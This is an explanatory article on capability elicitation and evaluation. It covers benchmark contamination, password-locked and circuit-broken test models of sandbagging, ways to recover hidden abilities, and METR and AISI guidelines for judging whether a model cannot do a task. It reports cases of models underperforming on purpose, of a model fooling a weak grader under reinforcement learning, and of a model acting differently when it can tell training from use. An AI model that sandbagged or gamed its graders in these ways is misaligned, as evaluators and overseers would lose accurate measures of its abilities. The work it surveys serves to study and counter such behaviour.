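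The procedure also raised scores on a clinical benchmark, MIMIC-CDM, which has no training set. The model reads a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, then names which of four conditions the patient has. This time the first stage used four labelled cases, one for each condition. Google's Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and its medical model MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B reached about the same accuracy as human doctors.

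These results show how much a low score can understate a small model's ability on an unfamiliar task. They don't show that such a model could replace a doctor, because it received all the information at once. A doctor has to decide which tests to order, and Wang and Heckel did not use the version of the benchmark that requires this decision.

The labelled examples were essential. When the researchers left out the first stage for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Because nearly all its answers agreed, it received nearly the full reward, but its accuracy was 25%. The method is also unsuitable for programming, where correct programs can look so different that a vote can't identify them.

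### Objections to equal practice

The most basic objection is that users don't receive the trained model. Someone choosing a chatbot needs to know how well it works as released, and failing to follow a question's format is a real fault in the product. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting both scores. The trained score matters more to a company that plans to fine-tune the model anyway, or to an evaluator worried about what others could do with published weights.

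The result also depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of worked solutions, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. With their method, changing the labelled example moved the score by less than one point. The method solves this problem for tasks with short answers, but an evaluator who uses ordinary fine-tuning could change a ranking just by choosing a different dataset.

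Closed models are the hardest case, because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is up to the companies to fix this. That may be fair, but until they do, evaluators can't compare many of the strongest models by giving them all the same training first.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, ordinary fine-tuning followed by testing took about 32 times as long as testing alone, and Wang and Heckel's procedure took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues suggest that evaluators could offset some of the added time by using fewer benchmarks, since model rankings agree more across benchmarks after fine-tuning.

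### New versions of old tests

Evaluators can check a closed model for contamination by changing the questions. Cheng and colleagues automated this with a language model that turns each problem into a template with blanks, a program that fills the blanks with suitable values, and another program that computes the answer. The second program must give the known answer when run on the original values. Experts checked the 220 competition-level problems produced this way and accepted all of them.

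The 16 models, which included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each problem five times. Their average accuracy on competition mathematics was:

| Source of the problems | Original problems | New versions | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 16 of 16 |

Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME but much less widely used. Scores on it barely changed, so the rewriting doesn't seem to make hard problems harder in general. Scores on AIME 2025, which had been public for less time than AIME 2024, fell half as much as scores on AIME 2024. The pattern was the same when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions instead of GPT-5. In one case, a model that had solved a problem about a square grid treated the grid in the new version as square when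 it wasn't.

These results suggest that the models had seen the original AIME problems or their solutions. But each year of AIME has only 30 problems, and the published margins of error account for differences between models, not the choice of problems. A few originals with unusually convenient numbers could explain part of the drop. Cheng and colleagues note that only the developers, who hold the training data, can confirm contamination. They propose repeating the comparison with problems published after every model's training ended, where accuracy should not fall.

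The drop was uneven enough to change the ranking. GLM-4.6 went from a tie for fourth place on the original AIME 2024 problems to twelfth on the new versions, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points.

Coding agents also do worse on modified tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a comparison designed by Lo and Lo (2026), who changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. This is weaker evidence than the AIME comparison, because there was no set of little-known tasks to show whether the changes made the work harder.

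A more specific sign is that Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes stated rules from a benchmark's hidden tests that its instructions had never mentioned. An automatic judge found this on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. For example, when asked to list its instructions for harmonising a melody, the model gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. A model might guess conventional choir ranges, so this example alone proves little, but the increase between versions is harder to explain by guessing.

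Rewording can have a similar effect on knowledge tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models, some of them from 2024, lost 7.0 points on average when 100 MMLU questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly. The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but those two figures each rest on only about 17 questions, because the 100 questions were spread over six subjects. Indirect questions can also be harder to understand.

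Without new questions, researchers can recalculate the old score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks a model's answer wrong if the model could recite the question. Across 20 benchmarks, this lowered ERNIE's average from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last among four base models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted score underestimates an individual model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the questions marked wrong even if it had never seen them. ERNIE's score on HumanEval, for example, fell from 100% to 3.7%, an unrealistically low estimate of its programming ability. The method can also miss leaks, because it counts only exact copies.

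Recognising a task doesn't always help much. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests whether models can design efficient algorithms for large optimisation problems taken from published papers. An audit found signs that Claude Fable 5 knew the source paper for 103 of 180 tasks. The researchers then removed every task that any of the models might have recognised, which left 74. Some mid-ranked models changed places, but the leaders in solution quality stayed the same.

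## Can evaluators recover an ability that they know is there?

When an elicitation method fails to raise a score, the method may be too weak or the model may lack the ability. Evaluators usually can't tell which, because nobody knows the best score an ordinary model could reach. To test a method, they need a model whose ability they have already measured.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by hiding an ability on purpose. A password-locked model answers well if its prompt contains a certain phrase, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers first use the phrase to measure what the model can do. They then try an elicitation method without the phrase and work out how much of the difference comes back:

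recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 42% after fine-tuning, recovery is 32/40, or 80%.

The password must not supply the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a translation prompt that includes a French-English dictionary would not count. Their usual password was a remark that the problem is special and needs careful reading, which gives a model little help with competition mathematics.

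Several later papers use locked models to study sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. But a locked model does badly because it was trained to follow a rule, not because it chooses to.

### How many demonstrations does it take?

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining the mistake in some code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on small sets of correct answers, going through each set many times.

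On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Its multiple-choice answers are single letters, so each example contains little information and is easy to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which they think weakens the test's conclusions.

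Even with good demonstrations, there was a large gap between how well the locked model explained code mistakes and how well it was known to be able to. The gap nearly closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. A correct demonstration can apparently still be hard for a particular model to copy.

Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, the models did as well in the other areas as if the examples had covered all of them. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. This transfer occurred even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

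Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics, because the locked model wrote too few correct solutions for training to reinforce. Fine-tuning the locked model first on a few mediocre demonstrations often made reinforcement learning succeed sooner.

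### Prompts, steering and a harder lock

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more methods and built a second kind of test model, the circuit-broken model. It also responds to a password, but training changes its activations (the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads text) whenever the password is absent. This makes the hidden ability harder to recover.

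On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs without changing its weights, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when evaluators have the access to do it, and their results suggest that combining methods helps.

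Newer measurements complicate that advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on Mistral models with both kinds of lock. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
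|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

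Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for the heads that became least coordinated with related heads when the model was locked, and trained a small adjustment to each.

Fine-tuning did badly on the password-locked models, probably because it used too few correct answers; Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Its results also varied greatly between runs. Prompting was unreliable because its results depended on the technique. The circuit-broken base model was more than twice as accurate when the start of the answer was written for it as when it was given five solved examples, so an evaluator who tried only the examples would have missed most of what the model could do.

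### Did steering fail, or did the researchers steer badly?

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. Steering usually adds a fixed amount to the activations along some direction. Le and colleagues instead set the activations' position along that direction to its average value in the unlocked model, at a few chosen layers. Average recovery for each model fell within these ranges:

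| Method | Lowest of the eleven models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% | 103% |
| Setting the position to its unlocked value | 94% | 101% |
| Setting the position to zero | 6% | 101% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0% | 3% |

The locks seem to work like a switch. In a small Qwen model, the position was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then rose steeply. Steering that stops short of that point recovers almost nothing, which could explain why ordinary steering failed.

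The new method also worked on models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, recovering 99% and 94% of the hidden ability in two password-locked Mistral models and 44% in Google's Gemma-2-9B. But Le and colleagues found the unlocked values by running the models with the password. As Niyigaba and colleagues point out, an evaluator who has the password doesn't need elicitation. A version of the method that never used the password recovered only about 28%.

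Circuit-broken models resisted this method as well. On the ones that Le and colleagues built, it recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, it seemed to recover 89% when the researchers scored only the probabilities of the answer letters. But the model's text was often incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they also required the answer to make sense.

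Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found the same divide. Changing the activations at one layer recovered at least 70% of the ability in 28 of 33 models with simpler locks, but in none of 15 circuit-broken models. Inserting stored activations from a prompt that contained the password fully unlocked the circuit-broken models. A wrong password in the same format worked about as well, so these models don't check for an exact phrase.

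### Larger models

The earliest experiments used small models, but later work suggests that fine-tuning still works on larger ones. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, including two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and another team examined them without knowing which were locked. Prompting was unreliable, and one of the locked models gained less from it than some ordinary models. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task recovered the full hidden performance of both locked models.

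Fine-tuning sometimes recovered more than the researchers had hidden. The password raised one model's score on a set of hacking challenges by 13 points, but a single demonstration raised it by about 35, which would be a recovery of roughly 270% under the formula. A model can therefore score higher than it does with the password. Fine-tuning may have brought out further ability or taught the model something new. It clearly could teach a model to win at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always responded in the same way and the model could copy the moves it had been shown.

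Fine-tuning also improved ordinary models, one of them by 10 points on GPQA-Diamond, so a large gain from fine-tuning is poor evidence that anyone hid the ability. Even with fine-tuning, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to fine-tune on the hacking task.

Comparing the model with a matched control could help. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports that models with a hidden behaviour, such as laziness, learned to show it broadly faster than their controls, for all five behaviours tested. However, these behaviours are propensities rather than abilities, and the evaluator of a new model may have no matched control.

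Taylor and colleagues also found that unlocking transfers less well between tasks when the lock covers fewer of them. A demonstration of a science question raised the hacking score of a model locked on many tasks by 17 points, but demonstrations of other tasks had no effect on the hacking score of a model locked only on the hacking challenges.

The largest of these test models was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). The researchers wanted to know whether evaluators could recover an ability when their demonstrations and grades came mostly from weaker models. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* gives these figures for mathematics, science and programming:

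| Training | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85% to 94% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 3.1 8B | Down to 40%, on mathematics |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99% |

Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weaker grader. Fine-tuning the model beforehand made it attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. The combination worked much less well if the model could tell training from later use. With the weakest supervisor, this reduced recovery on mathematics from 88% to 36%.

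Niyigaba and colleagues found large differences between models that had no lock in their weights and were simply instructed to answer wrongly. Five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from about 27% to 73%, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from about 17% to 20%. With LoRA fine-tuning, Llama reached 74% and Qwen 57%. An evaluator who had tested a method on one of these models could have badly misjudged how well it would work on the other.

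### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

If a method can't recover an ability that is known to be there, evaluators have little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in an ordinary model. Success on a locked model is weaker evidence about how well the method works on ordinary models, because the hidden ability may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained strong models to do the tasks well, then trained the locked models to imitate them. An ability that a model picked up incidentally from its original training data may take many more demonstrations to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results more informative about abilities that someone has hidden than about ordinary failures of elicitation.

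Most of the locks were also added after the model had been trained. To see whether this mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on a made-up task and locked them from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had been locked after training. The number of examples was still small, but the models had only 18 million parameters.

In other ways, an ordinary model's abilities may be easier to recover. Nobody has trained it to give poor answers, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU models to answer badly even after a correctly solved example. A single opening word brought out much of Olmo's skill at mathematics. The circuit-broken models are harder still, because their training was meant to resist elicitation. If a method fails to unlock one of them, it might still work on a model that has only been badly prompted.

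Building a test model can also damage it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers have focused on installing the behaviour they want to study, and should also check that the model keeps its general abilities and writes naturally. It presents pairs of test models that display the same behaviour about equally often but differ greatly in how well they hold a conversation. An evaluator's method could look better or worse depending on which of the two it was tested on.

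Finally, most of these experiments used short tasks with clear answers, and none used a frontier model. Fine-tuning also needs at least a few good demonstrations or a reliable way to check attempts, which may not exist for open-ended research or for work that no human can yet do. The password reveals only the ability that a prompt can bring out, so recovering all of it doesn't show what the same model could do with better tools or after a much longer training run.

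## When can an evaluator say that a model cannot do something?

An ordinary model may fail a test because of the setup rather than a lack of ability. A success is much easier to interpret, because genuinely completing a task shows that the model can do it.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, wrote in a heading that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", where sampling means having the model generate text. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, quotes an early version of the piece from July 2020, in which Gwern adds that when GPT-3 failed, there nearly always turned out to be a prompt and settings that worked.

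Some of the early failures were in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-3 scored below chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but Gwern reports that better prompts raised its score above 70%. When translating from French, GPT-3 did worse with OpenAI's ten-example prompt than with a prompt that had no examples, apparently because the examples looked like a story to continue. Gwern compares this to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the psychologist. The child can easily do badly on purpose, but a very high score is unlikely to be an accident.

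A model can still pass a test by accident. METR's 2024 guidelines warn evaluators about lucky guesses, scoring bugs that accept wrong solutions, and memorised solutions. Signs of memorisation include long verbatim quotations, a high score despite poor reasoning, and a finished program written in one go where people normally need several rounds of debugging. A surprisingly high score is not enough by itself to dismiss a success, and METR worries that evaluators could explain away unwelcome results. Once evaluators have ruled out luck, scoring bugs and memorisation, a single success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

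Gwern counts a model as able to do a task if any prompt gets it to succeed. Evaluators cannot try every prompt, and even determining whether a successful one exists can be computationally infeasible, so they have to judge that a model cannot do something from evidence that falls short of proof.

### What 300 failures rule out

Suppose a model fails n times in a row. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

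upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. Such small rates matter if many people use the model and can easily recognise a success, because a million attempts at a 0.1% success rate would produce about 1,000 successes.

The limit also depends on how the evaluator spreads the attempts. If all 300 attempts were at one task, the limit applies to that task. If the model tried 300 different tasks once each, the limit applies to the average over tasks of that kind, and the model might still solve one in a hundred of those tasks every time. With ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, the success rate on any particular task could still be as high as 26%.

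The calculation accounts only for bad luck within one setup. A comment in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* gives the extreme example of temperature 0, where GPT-3 always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If that answer is wrong, the model will fail every time, even if it would almost always succeed with some randomness and a way to rank its answers. Three hundred runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 therefore count as one attempt and give no useful limit.

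A score of zero also doesn't show how far the model is from succeeding. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Evaluators can learn more by giving credit for each stage of a task that a model completes, since a model that completes nine of ten stages may need only a slightly better scaffold to finish.

### The argument for "cannot"

Suppose an evaluator wants to conclude that a model can't break into a company's network on its own. The argument needs four premises:

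1. The test tasks represent the ability, so a model that could carry out a real attack would succeed at some of them.
2. The evaluators tried at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model could.
3. The remaining failures come from the model's limits and not from the test setup.
4. Methods that people discover later won't make up the difference.

The tasks give the most convincing evidence that a model can't carry out an attack when they are much easier than the attack. A model that can't edit a configuration file, even after fine-tuning, is very unlikely to manage weeks of work inside a network. Failure at a hard simulated attack is weaker evidence, because a real target may be less well defended or open to another approach. METR's *Resources*, which accompanied the guidelines, acknowledges that METR's early tasks measured general engineering and research skill and were not closely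 tied to particular threats.

A test can also be harder for a model than the real job would be. METR mentions online services that block an agent because it behaves like a bot, and tasks where human testers relied on information the agent couldn't access.

How hard evaluators need to try depends on who might use the model. AISI notes that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A novice with a chat window can try different prompts. A skilled programmer can build a scaffold, and a group that has the model's weights can fine-tune it. The group may therefore be able to get the model to carry out an attack when the novice cannot.

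METR gives another reason to do more than run the model as supplied. An outside evaluator may suspect that the developer trained the model to fail the specific test tasks while leaving most of the ability intact. Active elicitation makes this kind of cheating harder.

AISI's protocol is a checklist for doing this work consistently. Under it, researchers should establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of development. They should also fix obvious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They record failed attempts in a shared format so that colleagues don't repeat them.

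That record matters for a claim of inability because an unsuccessful search means little unless readers know what the researchers tried. But a checklist can't guarantee that the search was good enough. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A scaffold that worked well with an older model may therefore fail to show what a newer one can do.

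### Which failures are real?

METR wrote its guidelines to separate failures that a little more work would fix from those that it might not. Suppose an agent has to find out why a small neural network has stopped learning, and repair it. It could fail in any of these ways:

| Kind of failure | What the transcript might show | What evaluators do about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent finds the faulty line, explains how a person could fix it, and stops with most of its tokens unspent | Fix the problem and rerun or continue the task, or count the run as a success |
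| Real | The agent misunderstands how the network learns and keeps changing settings that have nothing to do with the fault | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems during development |
| Trade-off | The agent rereads the whole program after every small edit and runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or leave it if a reasonable fix during development didn't carry over |

METR suggests that a model's bad habit is probably spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and if it keeps pushing the model in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes a task is easier than it is has a habit that training can correct, whereas one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the difficulty is probably bad at judging it.

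Similarly, a failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if adding the same text to every prompt, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools, would fix it, but real if each task would need its own hint.

The full procedure works like this:

1. Evaluators give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available.
2. They run it on the development set and work on the most important causes of failure.
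3. They repeat this until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after the five most important.
4. They run the model on the test set, correct the failures that the rules allow, and leave the rest.
5. They read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why. A third party can check their decisions against the transcripts.

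The final score is partly hypothetical because evaluators may count a failed run as a success. The agent that stopped early might have made a different mistake if it had continued. METR accepts that the procedure can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious. It can also underestimate a model, for example if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a distinct failure.

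A "real" failure in this scheme is one without an obvious fix, though a fix may be found later. METR's examples from 2024 include the difficulty of fitting everything an agent needs for a long task into its context window, which many scaffolds now ease by summarising old messages automatically.

METR also lists warning signs that something is wrong with the evaluation:

- The model often fails even easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
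- It sometimes solves very hard ones, which may mean that a lucky guess is enough.
- Repeated runs of one task give wildly different scores, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.
- The score is much higher on the development set than on the test set, so the setup may be overfitted.
- The score drops substantially after evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts, which suggests that someone is gaming the result.

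Evaluators can test the whole procedure on a model whose abilities they already know, such as a password-locked one. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare at the end of an evaluation that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to show that no such way exists, because another team that tried 100 strategies might find one within a week. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them.

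### How large should a safety margin be?

A safety margin allows for improvements that evaluators haven't found. The simplest version is

measured score + expected later gain < threshold

Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that could score 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and it expects later methods to raise scores by as much as 15 points. A model that scores 30% now would stay below the threshold, since it could reach only 45%, but a model that scores 40% could reach 55% and would need the safeguards.

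It is hard to know how large the margin should be. METR suggests making a very rough estimate from the gains that earlier elicitation work produced, but those gains vary. A 15-point margin would have covered the 8 points that METR's own work added to GPT-4's score, but not the 25 points that OpenAI added to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing only two settings.

METR proposes checking margins afterwards. Another team can try to beat the original score, and evaluators can later compare their projection with what people achieved. If many evaluators did this, they would learn how large margins need to be. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back if the margin turns out to be too small.

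### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes several developers that added safeguards in 2025 without having shown that their models were dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra protections because it could not rule out that they would help people create biological weapons. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 because of the model's improved knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and Google DeepMind took extra precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

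Adding safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability is a sensible response to the asymmetry between successes and failures, because the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous before acting. But if developers always follow this rule, almost any capable model will need safeguards, including some that would have been harmless without them.

OpenAI used a different argument when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, it fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), that version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology. OpenAI says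 these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

Fine-tuning made this a much better test than prompting alone, since anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them too. The conclusion is only that gpt-oss is less capable than o3, an existing model that OpenAI considered acceptable, not that gpt-oss can't help with an attack. But o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor its use and add restrictions, while people can keep improving gpt-oss for as long as they like.

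### Why is it getting harder to show a limit?

To show that a model can't do something, evaluators need tasks that it fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that even its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed METR's estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR's data could not rule out a time horizon of more than eight working days. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the estimate was so uncertain because the test set had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of measuring it.

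Harder tests are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000, and that newer tests cost more. For another source of evidence, Anthropic asked its own researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company, and they said no. These researchers know more about the job than any benchmark covers, but they can judge only the setups they have used, and their employer has an interest in the answer.

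METR published another update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones.

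The update also includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These may be real limits, but they are difficult to confirm. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, and it is hard to write a program that checks whether a research idea is good. For the same reason, evaluators can't easily generate a thousand designs and automatically pick the best one. The methods that most improve scores on mathematics and programming are therefore much harder to apply here, so poor results could partly reflect weaker elicitation.

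### What research papers say about "AI"

Most published claims about what AI can't do come from ordinary research papers, whose authors rarely try as hard as a safety evaluator would to get a model's best performance. Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example. Researchers test GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt, no reasoning and no tools, and conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A news outlet then reports in a headline that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, although a much stronger model was available throughout.

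They used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education, programming, science and other fields. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general. GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026, well over a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind the papers were with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers didn't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model included in the index, the median gap was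 only 3.5 points.

Few papers describe the setup well enough for a reader to interpret a model's failure. Among papers with full text available, only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools reported whether it had access to them. Only about 1% reported every setting that applied to their model. Small weaknesses in a setup can also compound. If nine parts of a setup each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects multiply, the model keeps only 63% of it.

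Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference. They didn't rerun any study, so we can't tell from the audit how many negative conclusions are wrong. The age of the model still matters more for negative results. If GPT-4 could summarise a patient's notes well in 2024, a current model very probably can too, whereas a failure by GPT-4 would tell us little about current models.

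One proposal is a reporting checklist whose core takes about two sentences. Evaluators would state the exact model version, the kind of capability they claim to measure, and whether reasoning was on. The checklist wouldn't make the tests stronger, but it would make one model's failure harder to mistake for a limit of AI in general.

### Can elicitation overstate what users will get?

Strong elicitation can also mislead. A model that scored well with a custom scaffold and many attempts per question may disappoint a hospital whose doctors type a question into a chat window. A developer might delay or restrict a useful model because of a result that almost no user could reproduce.

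In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that test results already exaggerate what AI does at work. He compared task lengths estimated from METR's tests with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

These ratios are one commentator's calculation, and they don't isolate the effect of elicitation. The METR figures are extrapolations from a general capability index. Test tasks tend to have clear instructions and a definite end, while company work is messier, and a model might do badly at that work however well someone sets up the model. But the comparison is a good reason not to base a company's staffing on a benchmark.

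Evaluators can avoid some confusion by reporting one score for the model as ordinary users receive it and another for the strongest setup that a determined group could build. The gap between the two scores can shrink quickly, because anyone can copy a published prompt or scaffold in minutes, even though finding it may have taken an expert weeks.
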